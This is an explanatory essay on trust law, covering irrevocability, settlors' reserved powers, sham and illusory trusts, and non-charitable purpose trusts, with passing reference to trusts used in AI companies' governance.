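# Irrevocable trusts and purpose trusts as ways of giving up control for good

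## How a trust moves control from one person to another

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person owns property but must use it for someone else's benefit. English judges developed it over centuries, and lawyers in the United States and other countries with English legal roots use it for family fortunes, pensions, charities and blocks of company shares. A trust is irrevocable when the person who set it up has no power to cancel it. People often use an irrevocable trust when they want to hand over control of something and convince others that they will not take it back. Two leading developers of artificial intelligence rely on this or similar arrangements: a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business. How binding such an arrangement is depends on rules that judges mostly developed in disputes over inheritances and shares.

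### The parts of a trust

The settlor is the person or company that creates a trust and puts property into it. The trustee becomes the property's legal owner and must use it as the trust's terms require. The beneficiary is the person the trustee holds the property for. For example, a woman might transfer shares to her brother to hold for her son. The brother's name goes into the company's register of shareholders, so he casts the votes and collects the dividends. Only he can sell the shares, but he may not keep any of the proceeds for himself.

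Lawyers call the brother's position legal ownership and the son's equitable ownership. The son's interest is also property, even if he waits decades for a payment. According to CALI's *3 Categories of Private Trusts*, a chapter of a law-school textbook, the beneficiaries' ownership begins when a lifetime trust is created. In *Nat'l Newark & Essex Banking Co. v. Rosahl*, on vLex, a New Jersey court similarly reasoned that the property had left the giver and vested in the trustee for the beneficiaries, although some of them would receive nothing until the giver died.

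Fiduciary duty, the duty to use a power for the trust's ends and not for one's own, ties the two halves together. A trustee who votes shares to get himself a well-paid job breaches this duty, even if the trust's terms let him vote as he thinks best. The duty matters only if someone can take the trustee to court, and in an ordinary trust the beneficiary can. For example, Morris Nichols' *Kathryn Mennen et al v Fiduciary Trust International* describes how beneficiaries of a trust that George S. Mennen created in 1970 sued its trustees in Delaware for breach of fiduciary duty and claimed more than $100 million.

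A settlor who is neither trustee nor beneficiary ordinarily has no standing, meaning no right to bring the matter before a court. Nor do people who merely stand to gain if the trustees do their job well. The Delaware Court of Chancery (1940) applied that rule to a utility company whose shares sat in a trust. The company might well profit from good voting by the trustees, but the settlor had not meant to give it an interest, so it was no beneficiary and could enforce nothing. (A trust for a purpose has no beneficiaries at all, and someone else must then have the right to sue.)

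### When the transfer is complete

A settlor is not bound until the property has been transferred. The leading case is *Milroy v Lord*, which the English Court of Appeal in Chancery decided in 1862. A Mr Medley wanted a Mr Lord to hold some bank shares in trust. PastPaperHero's *Equity & Perfecting Imperfect Gift* recounts that the bank never entered Lord's name in its books. Legal title could not pass without that entry, so the shares still belonged to Medley.

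Under Lord Justice Turner's judgment, a settlor can create a trust in two ways. He can transfer the property to a trustee, doing everything that transferring that kind of property requires of him, or he can declare that he himself now holds it as trustee. If he attempts a transfer and it fails, the court will not treat it as a declaration, because there is "no equity in this Court to perfect an imperfect gift" and every failed gift would otherwise become a valid trust.

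Later judges have relaxed the rule but kept it. In a Privy Council judgment, Lord Browne-Wilkinson (2000) considered the case of Thakurdas Choithram Pagarani, who created a philanthropic foundation shortly before he died and purported to give it his wealth. Courts in the British Virgin Islands had held that he did too little to complete the gift. The Privy Council held that he had done enough, because he was one of the foundation's trustees and so a trustee already held the property. Two years later the English Court of Appeal, in the judgment reprinted in Oxford University Press' *Annotated Case Reading*, let a nephew keep 400 company shares that were still registered in his late aunt's name. But courts still sometimes apply the strict version. Harneys, in *Cayman Islands Court of Appeal holds that it has no jurisdiction* (2024), reports that a court declined to complete an unfinished gift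 even though it sympathised with the person who lost out.

A trust document can also look valid but create no trust if the settlors did not mean it to be final. Wilbert and Genevieve Gore, who founded the company behind GORE-TEX fabric, signed a trust document in May 1972 before two witnesses and a notary. It covered 1,000 shares in their family holding company and stated that the trust was irrevocable. In October they signed another for the same shares, with a different formula for dividing them among their grandchildren. Decades later, one branch of the family, which stood to receive more under the May version, argued that the Gores had already given the shares away in May and could not give them away again in October.

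The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Otto, et al v. Gore, et al* (2012). The Gores had created 27 other trusts, and each time they signed two originals, put a coloured backing sheet on them, initialled the list of property, sent a copy to their lawyer and asked the tax authority for an identification number. In May they did none of this. They told nobody about the document, and the next day Wilbert wrote to the lawyer about the terms "as now drafted". The court concluded that the May trust had never existed, even though the document declaring it irrevocable was signed and notarised. The trial judge, Noble (2011), had reached the same result for a different reason in *In the Matter of Trust for Grandchildren of Wilbert L. and Genevieve W. Gore*. He thought that the May trust was real but that the Gores had kept the right to revoke it, whatever its text said.

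### Why regret is not enough

Once the transfer is complete, the giver cannot take the property back. In *Re Bowden* (1936), a woman who expected to become a nun and take a vow of poverty transferred her property to trustees for other people. She later left the convent and asked for it back. Mr Justice Bennett refused, because she had lost all interest in the property when the trustees received it. The English Court of Appeal had reached the same result in *Paul v Paul* (1882), where a husband and wife could not take money back from their marriage settlement because the wife's next of kin had rights under the completed trust.

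Those relatives had paid nothing for their rights. A court will not force a giver to finish a gift, so they could not have enforced the trust before it was complete. Once it was complete, it no longer mattered that they had not paid, because they already owned something, and a court that let the settlor change her mind would be taking it from them. A settlor also cannot undo the trust by giving the same property away again. Noble cites a 1950 Delaware decision that upheld a 1941 irrevocable trust of stock and struck down a second trust that someone purported to fund with the same stock in 1946.

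A settlor is still bound by the trust if she changes her mind, but may not be if she never meant to sign what she signed. In an ordinary contract, a court that corrects the text for mistake must find that both sides shared the mistake. Because nobody gives anything in return for a voluntary trust, Vice Chancellor Short (1964) held in *Roos v. Roos* that the settlor's own mistake was enough. Evidence from the time of signing usually determines whether a case is one of mistake or later regret. Fraud and undue influence can also undo a trust.

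### What happens when the document is silent

Under the common law inherited from England, a completed trust is irrevocable unless the settlor reserved a power to revoke it. The Illinois Appellate Court stated the rule in almost those words in *Harris Trust & Savings Bank v. Morse* (1925).

Much of the United States has since reversed this rule. The Uniform Trust Code is a model statute that most states have adopted in some form, according to Young Conaway (2018), a Delaware law firm. Under its section 602, which the Maine Legislature's *Revocation or amendment of revocable trust* enacts, the settlor may revoke or amend a trust unless its terms expressly make it irrevocable. The change does not apply to older trusts. Maine exempts trusts under documents signed before July 2005, and the Utah Code's section of the same name (2025) exempts those from before May 2004. Florida switched in July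 2007, as PTM Trust and Estate Law explains, and its older trusts keep the old rule. So if a trust document has no clause on revocation, whether the settlor can revoke the trust can depend on both the state and the document's date.

Delaware has its own trust statute, and its judges have stayed closer to the common law. The fullest discussion is in *DuPont v. DuPont* (Counsel Stack's text). Amy du Pont had put shares into a trust in 1928 and wanted them back. The Chancellor, Delaware's senior trust judge, held that a trust does not become revocable merely because the settlor received nothing for it. He added that a settlor who reserved no power to revoke can still revoke the trust by proving a mistake.

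The judges had disagreed over what counts as proof of a mistake. One earlier Chancellor endorsed a textbook rule that the lack of a power to revoke is itself initial evidence of a mistake if the settlor showed no deliberate intent to be bound and had no motive for it. His successor read the earlier decision as having rejected that part of the rule. For anyone who wants a Delaware trust to hold, the safe course is to state in writing that it is irrevocable and why.

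Even that is not enough if the settlor is the only person who benefits. In 1940 George Weymouth put securities and cash into a Delaware trust, hoping to save inheritance tax. He would receive the income for life, and the fund would go to his estate after his death. The document read "This trust shall be irrevocable." Five years later he told the trustees to give everything back. Vice-Chancellor Pearson ordered the trust ended because nobody else had rights that a court could protect.

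Du Pont had tried a similar argument and lost on it. Her trust also paid her the income for life, but after her death the shares went to her children if she had any, whatever her will said, and in some cases to her brothers and sisters. Her argument failed because of these other people's rights, even though some of them were not yet born. An irrevocable trust is hard to undo much more because someone else has a right to the property than because the trust is called irrevocable.

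### Three things that "giving up control" can mean

A settlor can lose the legal power to undo the transfer, the power to direct how the trustees use the property, and actual influence over the trustees. The cases show that she can lose some of these without losing the others, although people tend to speak as if they went together.

The utility shares in the 1940 Delaware case belonged to H. M. Byllesby and Company, an investment bank. Byllesby owned 75 per cent of one class of shares in Standard Power and Light, and through that company it could control the election of most directors of one of the country's largest electricity groups. A new federal law would have made Byllesby a regulated "holding company". To avoid this, it agreed in 1936 to put its shares "irrevocably" into a voting trust, in which trustees cast the votes while the depositor keeps the right to the dividends. Three trustees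 were to vote the shares for ten years in their "unrestricted discretion".

The federal Securities and Exchange Commission doubted that a voting trust could ever fully cut off the control that comes with owning a block of shares, except perhaps a trust set up to wind a company down. It also found that the original trustees' past connections and shareholdings kept them from being wholly independent. New trustees had taken over by the time the case reached the Delaware Court of Chancery, which described them as men of high character who had no link to Byllesby and voted as they saw fit. The court found no attempt by Byllesby to direct them. On this evidence, Byllesby had given up both direction and influence, but it could still end the trust whenever it liked because it was the sole depositor and sole beneficiary. The court let it do so. The trustees objected that their voting power brought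 them position, prestige and interesting work, but their objection failed because a trust does not exist for the trustees' benefit.

Settlors commonly keep control of trusts that they cannot revoke. *The illusory trust*, an article in the journal *Trusts and Estates*, describes settlors who control the property they gave up through powers reserved for them in the trust's terms, even though they cannot reclaim it and their creditors and divorcing spouses cannot reach it. Trust law has traditionally tolerated such arrangements.

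A settlor's practical influence is harder to see than legal control, because it need not appear in any document. Wilbert Gore understood the legal limits well. In August 1972 he wrote to his lawyer that he and his wife would be unable to change the method of distribution, benefit from the trust, or force anyone to hold on to the stock so that the family kept voting control. An older Gore trust, from 1964, shows that a settlor can still influence an irrevocable trust. Its terms left payments of capital to a trust adviser's judgement of what a child needed. In 1999 the Gores' daughter Susan asked her mother, by then a widow, for 368 shares from it. The Delaware Supreme Court records that her mother authorised the release of 336 over the adviser's objection. Her mother may have held some formal office in the trust by then, but either way a settlor's wish prevailed, 35 years after the gift, over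 that of the person whom the terms named to decide.

### A founder with 60 votes

Suppose a company has 100 votes and its founder holds 60. A majority elects the directors, so she chooses the whole board. She transfers her shares to three trustees, who decide by majority. The company enters their names in its register. The trust is irrevocable under its terms, and she is not a beneficiary.

Any two of the trustees can now choose the board. The founder has no votes, and the holders of the other 40 are as powerless as before. Courts are slow to help people in their position. *Delegation of Director's Principal Duties Insufficient to Invalidate a Voting Trust*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes a voting trust that shut the majority shareholders of a holding company out of control of its subsidiaries. The shareholders asked Delaware's courts to break the trust, complaining that the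 people in charge were perpetuating themselves. They showed no fraud or abuse, and they lost.

A route back is any way for a person who gave up control to regain it or influence how it is used. The founder has six to consider, and the word "irrevocable" in her document applies only to revocation.

1. She revokes the trust, because she never completed it, signed it by mistake or kept a power to cancel it after all.
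2. She uses a reserved power, such as a right to tell the trustees how to vote.
3. She picks the trustees, or wins over two of the three, and they cast the 60 votes as she would have done.
4. Someone changes the terms, perhaps with a court's approval or by decanting, a trustee's transfer of the assets into a new trust with different terms, which a Delaware judge called a "null act" in the case that Fox Rothschild's *Delaware Court of Chancery Underscores Limits on Trust Decanting* describes.
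5. The assets, or the power that came with them, move out of the trust's reach: the company sells its business to another that she controls, or issues her 20 new votes, which leaves the trust with 60 out of 120 and no majority.
6. She persuades a legislature, a regulator or a public prosecutor to act, and the state removes the trustees, overrides the terms or takes the shares.

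## Powers the settlor keeps, and trusts that courts look through

In December 1958 Milliken Byrum transferred some of his shares in three small companies he controlled to a trust for his children. The trust document called the trust irrevocable and said that Byrum kept no rights over it "except as set forth herein". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Byrum* (1972), the exceptions let him vote the shares for the rest of his life, block their sale, approve or refuse investments, and replace the trustee, an independent bank, with another corporate trustee.

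These powers, which the settlor keeps over the trust, are called reserved powers. None of Byrum's let him cancel the trust, so it could still be called irrevocable. Other settlors keep a power to tell the trustee what to buy and sell, or to add and remove beneficiaries. A settlor who directs the trust's investments decides whether it keeps a company, and one who votes its shares can run the company much as before. A power to replace trustees looks weaker, since a new trustee takes on the old one's duties. The power over beneficiaries can be the strongest, because a settlor who can add herself and remove everyone else can make the trust's property her own again.

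### Statutes that allow long lists of powers

Judges in the common-law countries never settled how much power a settlor could keep. Ogier, an offshore law firm, explains that this left doubt about whether a settlor who kept controlling the assets had really intended to create a trust. The Cayman Islands legislated in 1998 to remove the doubt. Section 14(1) of its Trusts Act now lists powers that a settlor may keep, or give to someone else, without making the trust invalid. The list begins with the power to revoke, vary or amend the trust, according to Mondaq's *Reserved Powers Trusts in the Cayman Islands*, and includes the power to give the trustee binding directions about investments. Since 2017 a settlor has also been able to keep the power to decide who receives income and capital, according to Mondaq's *New Revision of Trusts Legislation in Cayman*.

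Jersey added a similar list to its trusts law in 2006, as Article 9A. The list includes powers to direct investments and to appoint or remove trustees and beneficiaries. Under Bermuda's *Trusts (Special Provisions) Amendment Act 2014*, a settlor may combine any or all of the listed powers with a limited personal interest in the trust's income or capital.

These statutes settle whether a trust exists, not who controls it, so a trust's validity is no evidence that the settlor has given up control. For example, a Cayman settlor could leave out the power to revoke, call her trust irrevocable, and keep most of the other powers on the list. The trust would be valid even though she could direct nearly everything the trustee does.

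### Shams

Courts have two main ways of finding that a settlor never gave anything up. One is to call the trust a sham. The usual definition comes from Lord Justice Diplock in the English case *Snook v London and West Riding Investments* (1967). A document is a sham if all the parties to it intend it to give other people, or a court, the appearance of rights and duties that differ from the real ones. For a trust, the settlor and the trustee must normally share this intention. If the settlor privately plans to ignore the terms but the trustee takes them seriously, the trust is not a sham.

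In *Rahman v Chase Bank* (1991), the Royal Court of Jersey struck down a trust after the settlor's widow challenged it. The settlor had kept wide powers over the capital, and in practice the trustee had followed his instructions as an agent would. The court relied partly on an old Norman maxim, *donner et retenir ne vaut* (roughly, nobody can give a thing and keep it), which Jersey's trusts statute now excludes. The court also called the trust a sham because the settlor had only made it look like a gift.

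Proving that a trust is a sham is hard. In the Privy Council's *Webb v Webb* (2020), a dispute between spouses in the Cook Islands, the trial judge found the husband's evidence evasive and thought he had been cavalier in running his family trust. She still refused to call it a sham, because she was not persuaded that he had set it up as a pretence. The higher courts accepted her finding. The sham test can miss the settlors who keep the most power, because they have no need to pretend when the trust document openly gives it to them.

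### Powers that amount to ownership

The other approach is to ignore what the settlor intended and look at what his powers allow him to do. The leading case is the Privy Council's *Tasarruf Mevduati Sigorta Fonu v Merrill Lynch Bank and Trust Company (Cayman)* (2011), known as TMSF. The Privy Council sits in London and hears final appeals from several island jurisdictions. TMSF, the Turkish state body that deals with failed banks, held a US$30 million judgment against a Mr Demirel, whose group of companies had owned one of those banks. In 1999 he had created two Cayman trusts, mainly for himself and his wife, with a Merrill Lynch company as trustee. The trusts held about US$24 million, and he had kept a power to revoke them.

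Everyone agreed that the trusts were valid, but they disputed whether a creditor could reach the power to revoke them. Creditors can take a debtor's property, but English judges had traditionally held that a power was not property. One wrote in 1886 that a power to give oneself an estate was no more property than "the power to write a book or to sing a song". The Chief Justice of the Cayman Islands refused TMSF's request, fearing that granting it "would strike at the very heart of the trust concept".

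The Privy Council ordered Demirel to delegate his power to revoke the trusts to receivers, people whom a court appoints to collect assets. He owed nobody a duty when he used the power, and his only choice was whether to use it in his own favour, so the judges regarded his rights as "tantamount to ownership". Cayman's statute allows a settlor to keep a power to revoke, but it did not stop a creditor from getting hold of Demirel's. His case is an easy one because the trusts were openly revocable. The New Zealand courts faced a harder case, in which the settlor could reach the property by using several powers together.

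Mondaq's *Clayton v Clayton Trust Busting* describes a trust that a Mr Clayton declared in 1999. He was its settlor, its trustee and, along with his wife and children, one of the people the trustee could choose to pay. As trustee he had unfettered discretion, did not have to consider every beneficiary's interests, and could deal with the trust for his own benefit despite the conflict of interest. He could also add and remove beneficiaries.

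When the marriage ended, two lower courts called the trust "illusory", meaning that no real trust existed even though Clayton had not set out to deceive anyone. In *Clayton v Clayton* (2015), the New Zealand Court of Appeal rejected that label and held that the clause on adding and removing beneficiaries was by itself a general power of appointment, which is a power to give property to anyone, including oneself. According to Law Journals' summary of the 2016 appeal, also called *Clayton v Clayton*, the New Zealand Supreme Court set aside the finding about that clause, agreed that the trust was not a sham and saw no need to decide whether it was illusory. It held that all of Clayton's powers together amounted to a general power of appointment and were therefore property for the purposes of the divorce, worth as much as the trust's net assets.

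The Cook Islands case went further. Mr Webb, a New Zealand entrepreneur, set up the Arorangi Trust soon after his marriage in December 2005. He was its settlor and sole trustee, and he and his son were its only beneficiaries. He also made himself its "Consultant", who could dismiss the trustee and had to consent to any change the trustee made to the terms. Under clause 10 he could, as settlor, name himself sole beneficiary.

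The Cook Islands Court of Appeal tested whether Webb had given up the trust property by asking whether he could recover it alone and as he pleased. He could not if a critical step needed the assent of "a truly independent person", or if someone could hold him to a fiduciary duty.

The Privy Council reached the same result but read the document more closely. As trustee, Webb could pay himself the whole fund, and another clause let him act despite conflicts of interest. Lord Kitchin held that this clause did not release Webb from a trustee's duties, so his powers as trustee were still limited. But Webb held the power in clause 10 as settlor, and in that role he owed no one a fiduciary duty. His rights were "indistinguishable from ownership", so the trust was invalid. Another trust, which Webb arranged after the couple separated, was also invalid. A business colleague had acted as its settlor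 and put in NZ$10, but Lord Kitchin inferred that the colleague was Webb's nominee.

Collas Crill's *Untangling the Webb* (2020) attributes the result to the cumulative effect of Webb's powers. That fits *Clayton* better. In *Webb*, Kitchin thought clause 10 "amply sufficient" without the rest, so a settlor cannot feel safe merely because her list of powers is short. (The English *Pugachev* case, in which the settlor held his powers as protector, a person other than the trustee who holds powers over a trust, belongs to the same line, though McDermott's *Balance of Power* notes that the Privy Council did not mention it.)

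*More about illusory trusts*, an article in the journal *Trusts & Trustees*, argues that rights "tantamount" to ownership are not the same as ownership, and that in *Webb* the Privy Council went beyond the New Zealand decision it claimed to follow. The criticism has some force, because the New Zealand court could count Clayton's powers as his property without declaring the trust void, while Webb's son lost his place in a trust that the judge thought his father had sincerely meant to create. Both courts did agree, however, that in each case one man had enough control to take all the trust property.

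In a later case, *Cooper v Pinney* (2024), a woman who had worked for years on a farm in her partner's family trust argued unsuccessfully before the New Zealand Supreme Court that his powers over the trust were property too. According to Edmonds Judd's *Supreme Court*, a law firm's summary, the judges distinguished *Clayton* because fiduciary duties constrained Mr Pinney's powers. A person can therefore hold several offices in a trust without his powers counting as property, if he must answer to someone for how he uses them.

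### Byrum's votes

Byrum's case is the clearest example of a settlor giving away wealth while keeping control. He could never take back the shares he put in trust, but he could still vote them. The trust held 12, 48 and 46 per cent of the three companies, and together with the shares he still owned, Byrum could vote 71, 83 and 88 per cent.

When Byrum died in 1964, the tax authority wanted to tax the trust's shares as part of his estate. Under section 2036 of the federal tax code, an estate includes property that a person gave away while keeping, for life, either its "possession or enjoyment" or the right to choose who would enjoy it. The government argued that Byrum had kept both. His votes let him choose the directors, who set dividends. By raising or cutting dividends, he could shift money between the children who might receive income now and whoever would receive the shares later. Control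 also secured his job and gave him a say over any merger or liquidation.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three. Justice Powell wrote that a "right" in a tax statute means an "ascertainable and legally enforceable power", and Byrum had no legal right to order a dividend. The directors owed duties to all the shareholders, some of whom were unrelated to him and could sue. A small company might have no profits to pay out, and even if it paid a dividend, the bank alone decided which child received the trust's income. Powell also thought Byrum's job and his say over a merger were not a substantial present benefit from the shares he had given away. Powell did not deny that Byrum could choose the boards, but he reasoned that Byrum had given away stock and "did not transfer 'control'", since the trust never owned half of any company.

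Justice White, dissenting, pointed out that in its first five years the trust received $339 in dividends on shares that the tax authority later valued at $89,000. Byrum died in the sixth year, and the companies then raised the dividend from 10 cents a share to $2 and paid the trust $1,498. Powell replied that insurance on Byrum's life could explain the increase, and that the record contained nothing about the companies' earnings. The figures suggest but don't prove that Byrum had been holding the money back. White's other evidence is stronger. Buyers pay a premium for a controlling block of shares, and Byrum, who plainly valued the votes, had forbidden the bank to sell the trust's shares without his permission.

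Congress sided with White. Kane (1978), in *The Applicability of Section 2036(a) to Retained Voting Rights Devices*, quotes the House committee's view that voting rights are so significant that a donor who keeps them should be treated as still enjoying the stock. The first version of the rule, in 1976, contained a clerical error, referring to "retained" rather than transferred stock, and Congress rewrote it in 1978. Under the current subsection (b), in the U.S. Code's *Section 2036* (2011), keeping the right, directly or indirectly, to vote transferred shares of a "controlled corporation" counts as keeping the enjoyment of them. A corporation is controlled if the donor owned or could vote at least 20 per cent of its voting power at any time after the gift and within three years before death.

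The word "indirectly" was included in response to inventive planning. Kane describes two men whose estates escaped the tax under the old law. Mr Gilman voted his former shares as one of three trustees, and Mr Beckwith kept no formal right at all but received the trustees' proxies every year. The rule still affects people. Greenleaf Trust's *The IRC 2036b Trap* (2026) gives the example of a father who makes his lawyer the trustee but names himself "trust director" with the right to vote the shares for ten years. If he dies during that time, the shares count as his.

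Kane also suggested a way around the rule, though no court had yet tested the method. The owner divides the company's stock into voting and non-voting shares, gives away the non-voting shares and keeps the voting ones. He can give away most of the company's value this way and keep all the votes. Anthropic's founders can likewise give away most of their equity without losing their votes. Byllesby, the investment bank in the 1940 Delaware case, did the reverse when it gave its votes to trustees and kept collecting the dividends.

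### A settlor whom nobody sues

In each of these disputes, someone outside the trust wanted money. McPhail, in *Trust validity*, describes *Webb* as the latest in a line of cases that stop judgment debtors and divorcing spouses from sheltering assets they still control. Such cases arguably have little bearing on a settlor who is solvent, unmarried and up to date with her taxes, because she could use her reserved powers for decades without a court ever examining the trust.

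The objection is right about remedies. None of these courts ordered a settlor to stop exercising control. Demirel's power went to receivers so they could collect a debt. If the government had beaten Byrum's estate, his family would have paid more tax, but he would already have voted the shares until his death. A ruling that the trust is void is worse than no ruling for people who were counting on the handover, because the property then belongs to the settlor again.

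A federal tax ruling reprinted by Tax Notes comes closest to the case of a settlor with no adversary, because no creditor or spouse was involved. A donor gave shares to a charity and kept the right to vote them. The charity could collect the dividends and sell the shares. After the ruling, the donor still had the votes and lost only the tax deduction, which the tax authority refused because the vote was a substantial part of what a shareholder owns.

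The cases are more useful for judging whether a transfer is real. The Cook Islands test depends on what a settlor could do, whether or not anyone has complained, so an investor or a regulator can apply it to any trust document they can obtain. A settlor who fails the test can release the powers. Justice White observed that Byrum could have resigned his powers at any time, and took the fact that he hadn't as a sign of how much he valued them.

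But the test is too narrow for voting power, because it covers only whether the settlor could recover the property. Byrum would have passed it, since his children were the only beneficiaries, an independent bank held the shares, and he had no way to reclaim them. Yet he could choose the directors until he died. Congress's rule is the better guide because it depends on who can vote the shares and how large the block is. If the founder with 60 of her company's 100 votes transferred them to three strangers but kept the right to tell them how to vote, she would still choose the whole board even though she could not recover any shares.

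## Trusts for a purpose instead of people

A purpose trust serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries. The founder with 60 of her company's 100 votes might want one if she cares more about what the company does than about who gets rich from it. She could tell her trustees to vote the shares so that the company stays independent, or keeps making a medicine that earns little money. English judges have long refused to uphold such a trust unless its aim is charitable. Other places, including Delaware, now allow non-charitable purpose trusts by statute. Delaware law governs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

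### Why someone must be able to sue

Ann Cracherode left what remained of her estate to the Bishop of Durham, on trust for "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he approved. Her relatives objected, and in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), Sir William Grant held that the trust was void. Lord Eldon agreed on appeal in 1805, and the relatives got the money. Liberality could include a present to a rich friend, so the purpose was wider than charity, and no particular person could ask a court to make the bishop spend the money properly. The bishop claimed nothing for himself, but Grant reasoned that a court must be able to control a trustee, because "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership, and not trust".

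Lawyers call this rule the beneficiary principle. It guards against much the same problem that caused Mr Webb's trust in the Cook Islands to fail, which was that someone answered to nobody. In *Morice*, that person would have been the trustee rather than the settlor.

Charity is the main exception. The public benefits from a charitable trust, so a public official, usually the attorney general, can sue on the public's behalf. A trust can be benevolent without being legally charitable. Gary (2025), in *The Oregon Stewardship Trust*, mentions a trust for giving schoolchildren small sums to buy treats, which a court struck down for this reason. Courts also tolerated a few private purposes, such as looking after a grave or a dog. A willing trustee could carry these out, but nobody could force him to, and if he didn't, the property went back to the settlor's estate.

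The leading modern case is *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952). In 1945 Viscount Astor had put nearly all the shares in the company that published *The Observer* into a trust whose aims included good understanding between nations and protecting newspapers from takeover by large groups. Mr Justice Roxburgh held the trust void because nobody could enforce it and its aims were too vague for a court to tell whether the trustees were following them. The vagueness would have remained a problem even if Astor had named someone to enforce the trust.

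*Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969) offered a partial way around the beneficiary principle. Mr Justice Goff upheld a trust of land for a sports ground, mainly for a company's employees. He thought the principle was aimed at abstract purposes, whereas the employees plainly benefited from this one and could go to court. *Purpose trusts* (2026), a guide by the offshore law firm Appleby, reports that most specialists now prefer a narrower view, which requires both someone who can sue and identifiable people who would take the property if the purpose failed. *Denley* therefore supports a trust for a sports ground but would not have saved the Astor trust.

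### How long a purpose may last

A purpose can also outlive everyone who cares about it. The common-law rule against perpetuities limits how long people can tie up property. Roughly, the property's final owners must be identifiable no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. A settlor can provide for grandchildren not yet born, but not for whoever heads the family in 300 years.

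Charitable trusts can last forever. For other purpose trusts, courts used the same period to limit how long the trust itself could last. The limit was normally 21 years, because a purpose trust usually has no human lifetimes from which to measure the period. In 2009, England introduced a new period of 125 years for ordinary trusts but kept the old limit for these purpose trusts.

Many American states and offshore islands have relaxed or abolished these rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations*, a trust of shares or other personal property can last indefinitely. A trust can normally hold land directly for only 110 years. The trustees can avoid this limit by putting the land in a company, because shares count as personal property even if the company owns only land.

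In the Cayman Islands, ordinary trusts could last at most 150 years until a 2024 statute let settlors of new trusts opt out of the limit, according to Mourant's *Cayman Permits Disapplication of Rule Against Perpetuities* (2024). Cayman courts can now lift the limit from older trusts too. Harneys' *Into Perpetuity* (2026) reports what the firm believes was the first such order, which removed the end date in a family trust's original terms in March 2026.

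### What the statutes allow

The Uniform Trust Code, the American model statute, makes the most cautious change. Section 409 allows a trust for a non-charitable purpose, enforced by someone named in the trust document or, if no one is named, by someone a court appoints. Vermont Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* keeps the standard 21-year limit. The section has no procedure for changing the purpose, so a change generally has to go through the courts under the code's other provisions.

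Gary points out that the drafters had graves and small gifts in mind, not companies. A court can reduce a trust that holds more than it needs for its purpose. Under the matching section for animals, a court reduced the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog to $2 million. If a trust holds a company's shares, the risk is that a judge could decide it needs only some of them for its purpose. In several states, the surplus goes back to the settlor or her heirs.

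The time limit can have the same effect. Under Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, the trust ends after 21 years, and the property goes to the recipient named in the trust document. If none is named, it goes to the settlor, provided she is still alive. A founder who puts her shares in such a trust at 40 could therefore get them back at 61 without revoking the trust.

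Delaware removed both restrictions. Under section 3556 of title 12, in Counsel Stack's text, a trust may serve any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment". The trust document can name an enforcer, who can sue the trustees if they ignore the purpose. The Court of Chancery appoints one if nobody else is available. People with a particular interest in the purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but the document can take that right away. It can also give the enforcer the exclusive right to sue.

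Legislators wrote much of this into the section in August 2025. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) explains that receiving money from a purpose trust does not by itself make someone a beneficiary, so it gives them no right to demand accounts or interfere. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* applies to trusts "whenever created", including those that settlors signed under the earlier version.

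The Delaware Code's *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2025) lets the settlor, the trustees and everyone else with a fiduciary office rewrite an irrevocable trust if they all agree, even in ways that violate a material purpose of the trust. Beneficiaries would normally have to agree too, but a purpose trust has none, so the 2025 amendments require the consent of each serving enforcer instead. The trust document can rule out this procedure, but only expressly.

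Suppose the founder creates an irrevocable Delaware purpose trust to keep her company independent. She makes her lawyer the trustee and her brother the enforcer, and she forgets to exclude this procedure. The three of them could agree to replace the purpose, or even to add her as a beneficiary. If her brother has resigned and nobody has replaced him, the text seems to require only her and the lawyer to agree. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes a new way to fill vacant offices, but it would not help much because it requires the unanimous consent of beneficiaries. The trust can no longer be changed by this procedure once the settlor dies. A company does not die, so the procedure may remain available much longer when the settlor is a company.

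The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2026) allows other changes to the purpose only if it becomes unlawful or the trust would no longer serve any purpose. Even then, the property does not go back to the settlor.

Bermuda has allowed purpose trusts since 1989, and they can last indefinitely. It once required an enforcer but no longer does. According to Appleby, the settlor, a trustee or anyone with a sufficient interest can ask the court to enforce the trust, and the attorney general can step in if nobody else will. The court can also approve a change to the purposes. More parties can seek enforcement in Bermuda than in Delaware, but they include the settlor, who was supposed to have given up control.

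The Cayman Islands took the opposite approach with STAR ("special trusts, alternative regime") trusts, which can serve people, purposes or both. Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) confirms that only the enforcers have standing to enforce a STAR trust, so any human beneficiaries cannot. These trusts have never had a time limit. According to Collas Crill's *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR trusts*, the trust document can let someone, typically the trustee, reform the purposes if they become impossible, unlawful or obsolete. If it does not, the trustees can ask the court to redirect the trust to similar purposes. An article by lawyers on Mondaq notes that critics have doubted how effective enforcers are, but attributes these doubts to a poor understanding of the role.

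Oregon's 2019 statute is the only one of the five designed for owning a business. It creates a "stewardship trust" with three offices, and Oregon Revised Statutes' *Stewardship trust* bars anyone from holding two of them. A trustee owns the shares, a committee of at least three people decides how to vote them, and an enforcer oversees both. All of them owe fiduciary duties, and the trust may last forever if its terms provide for it.

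Unless the trust document provides otherwise, the committee can dismiss the enforcer without giving a reason, which weakens the separation between them. This power is limited, because the committee can choose the replacement only if the document allows it. The committee and the enforcers can also change or end the trust if they all agree.

### The trade-off

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sometimes agree to end it and divide the property. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could do this, which is a large part of its appeal to founders who want a company to stay as it is. Gary contrasts purpose trusts with benefit corporations, companies whose charters include social aims, because future owners can change the charter. However, a purpose trust may also leave nobody with a personal reason to complain when the trustees drift from the purpose.

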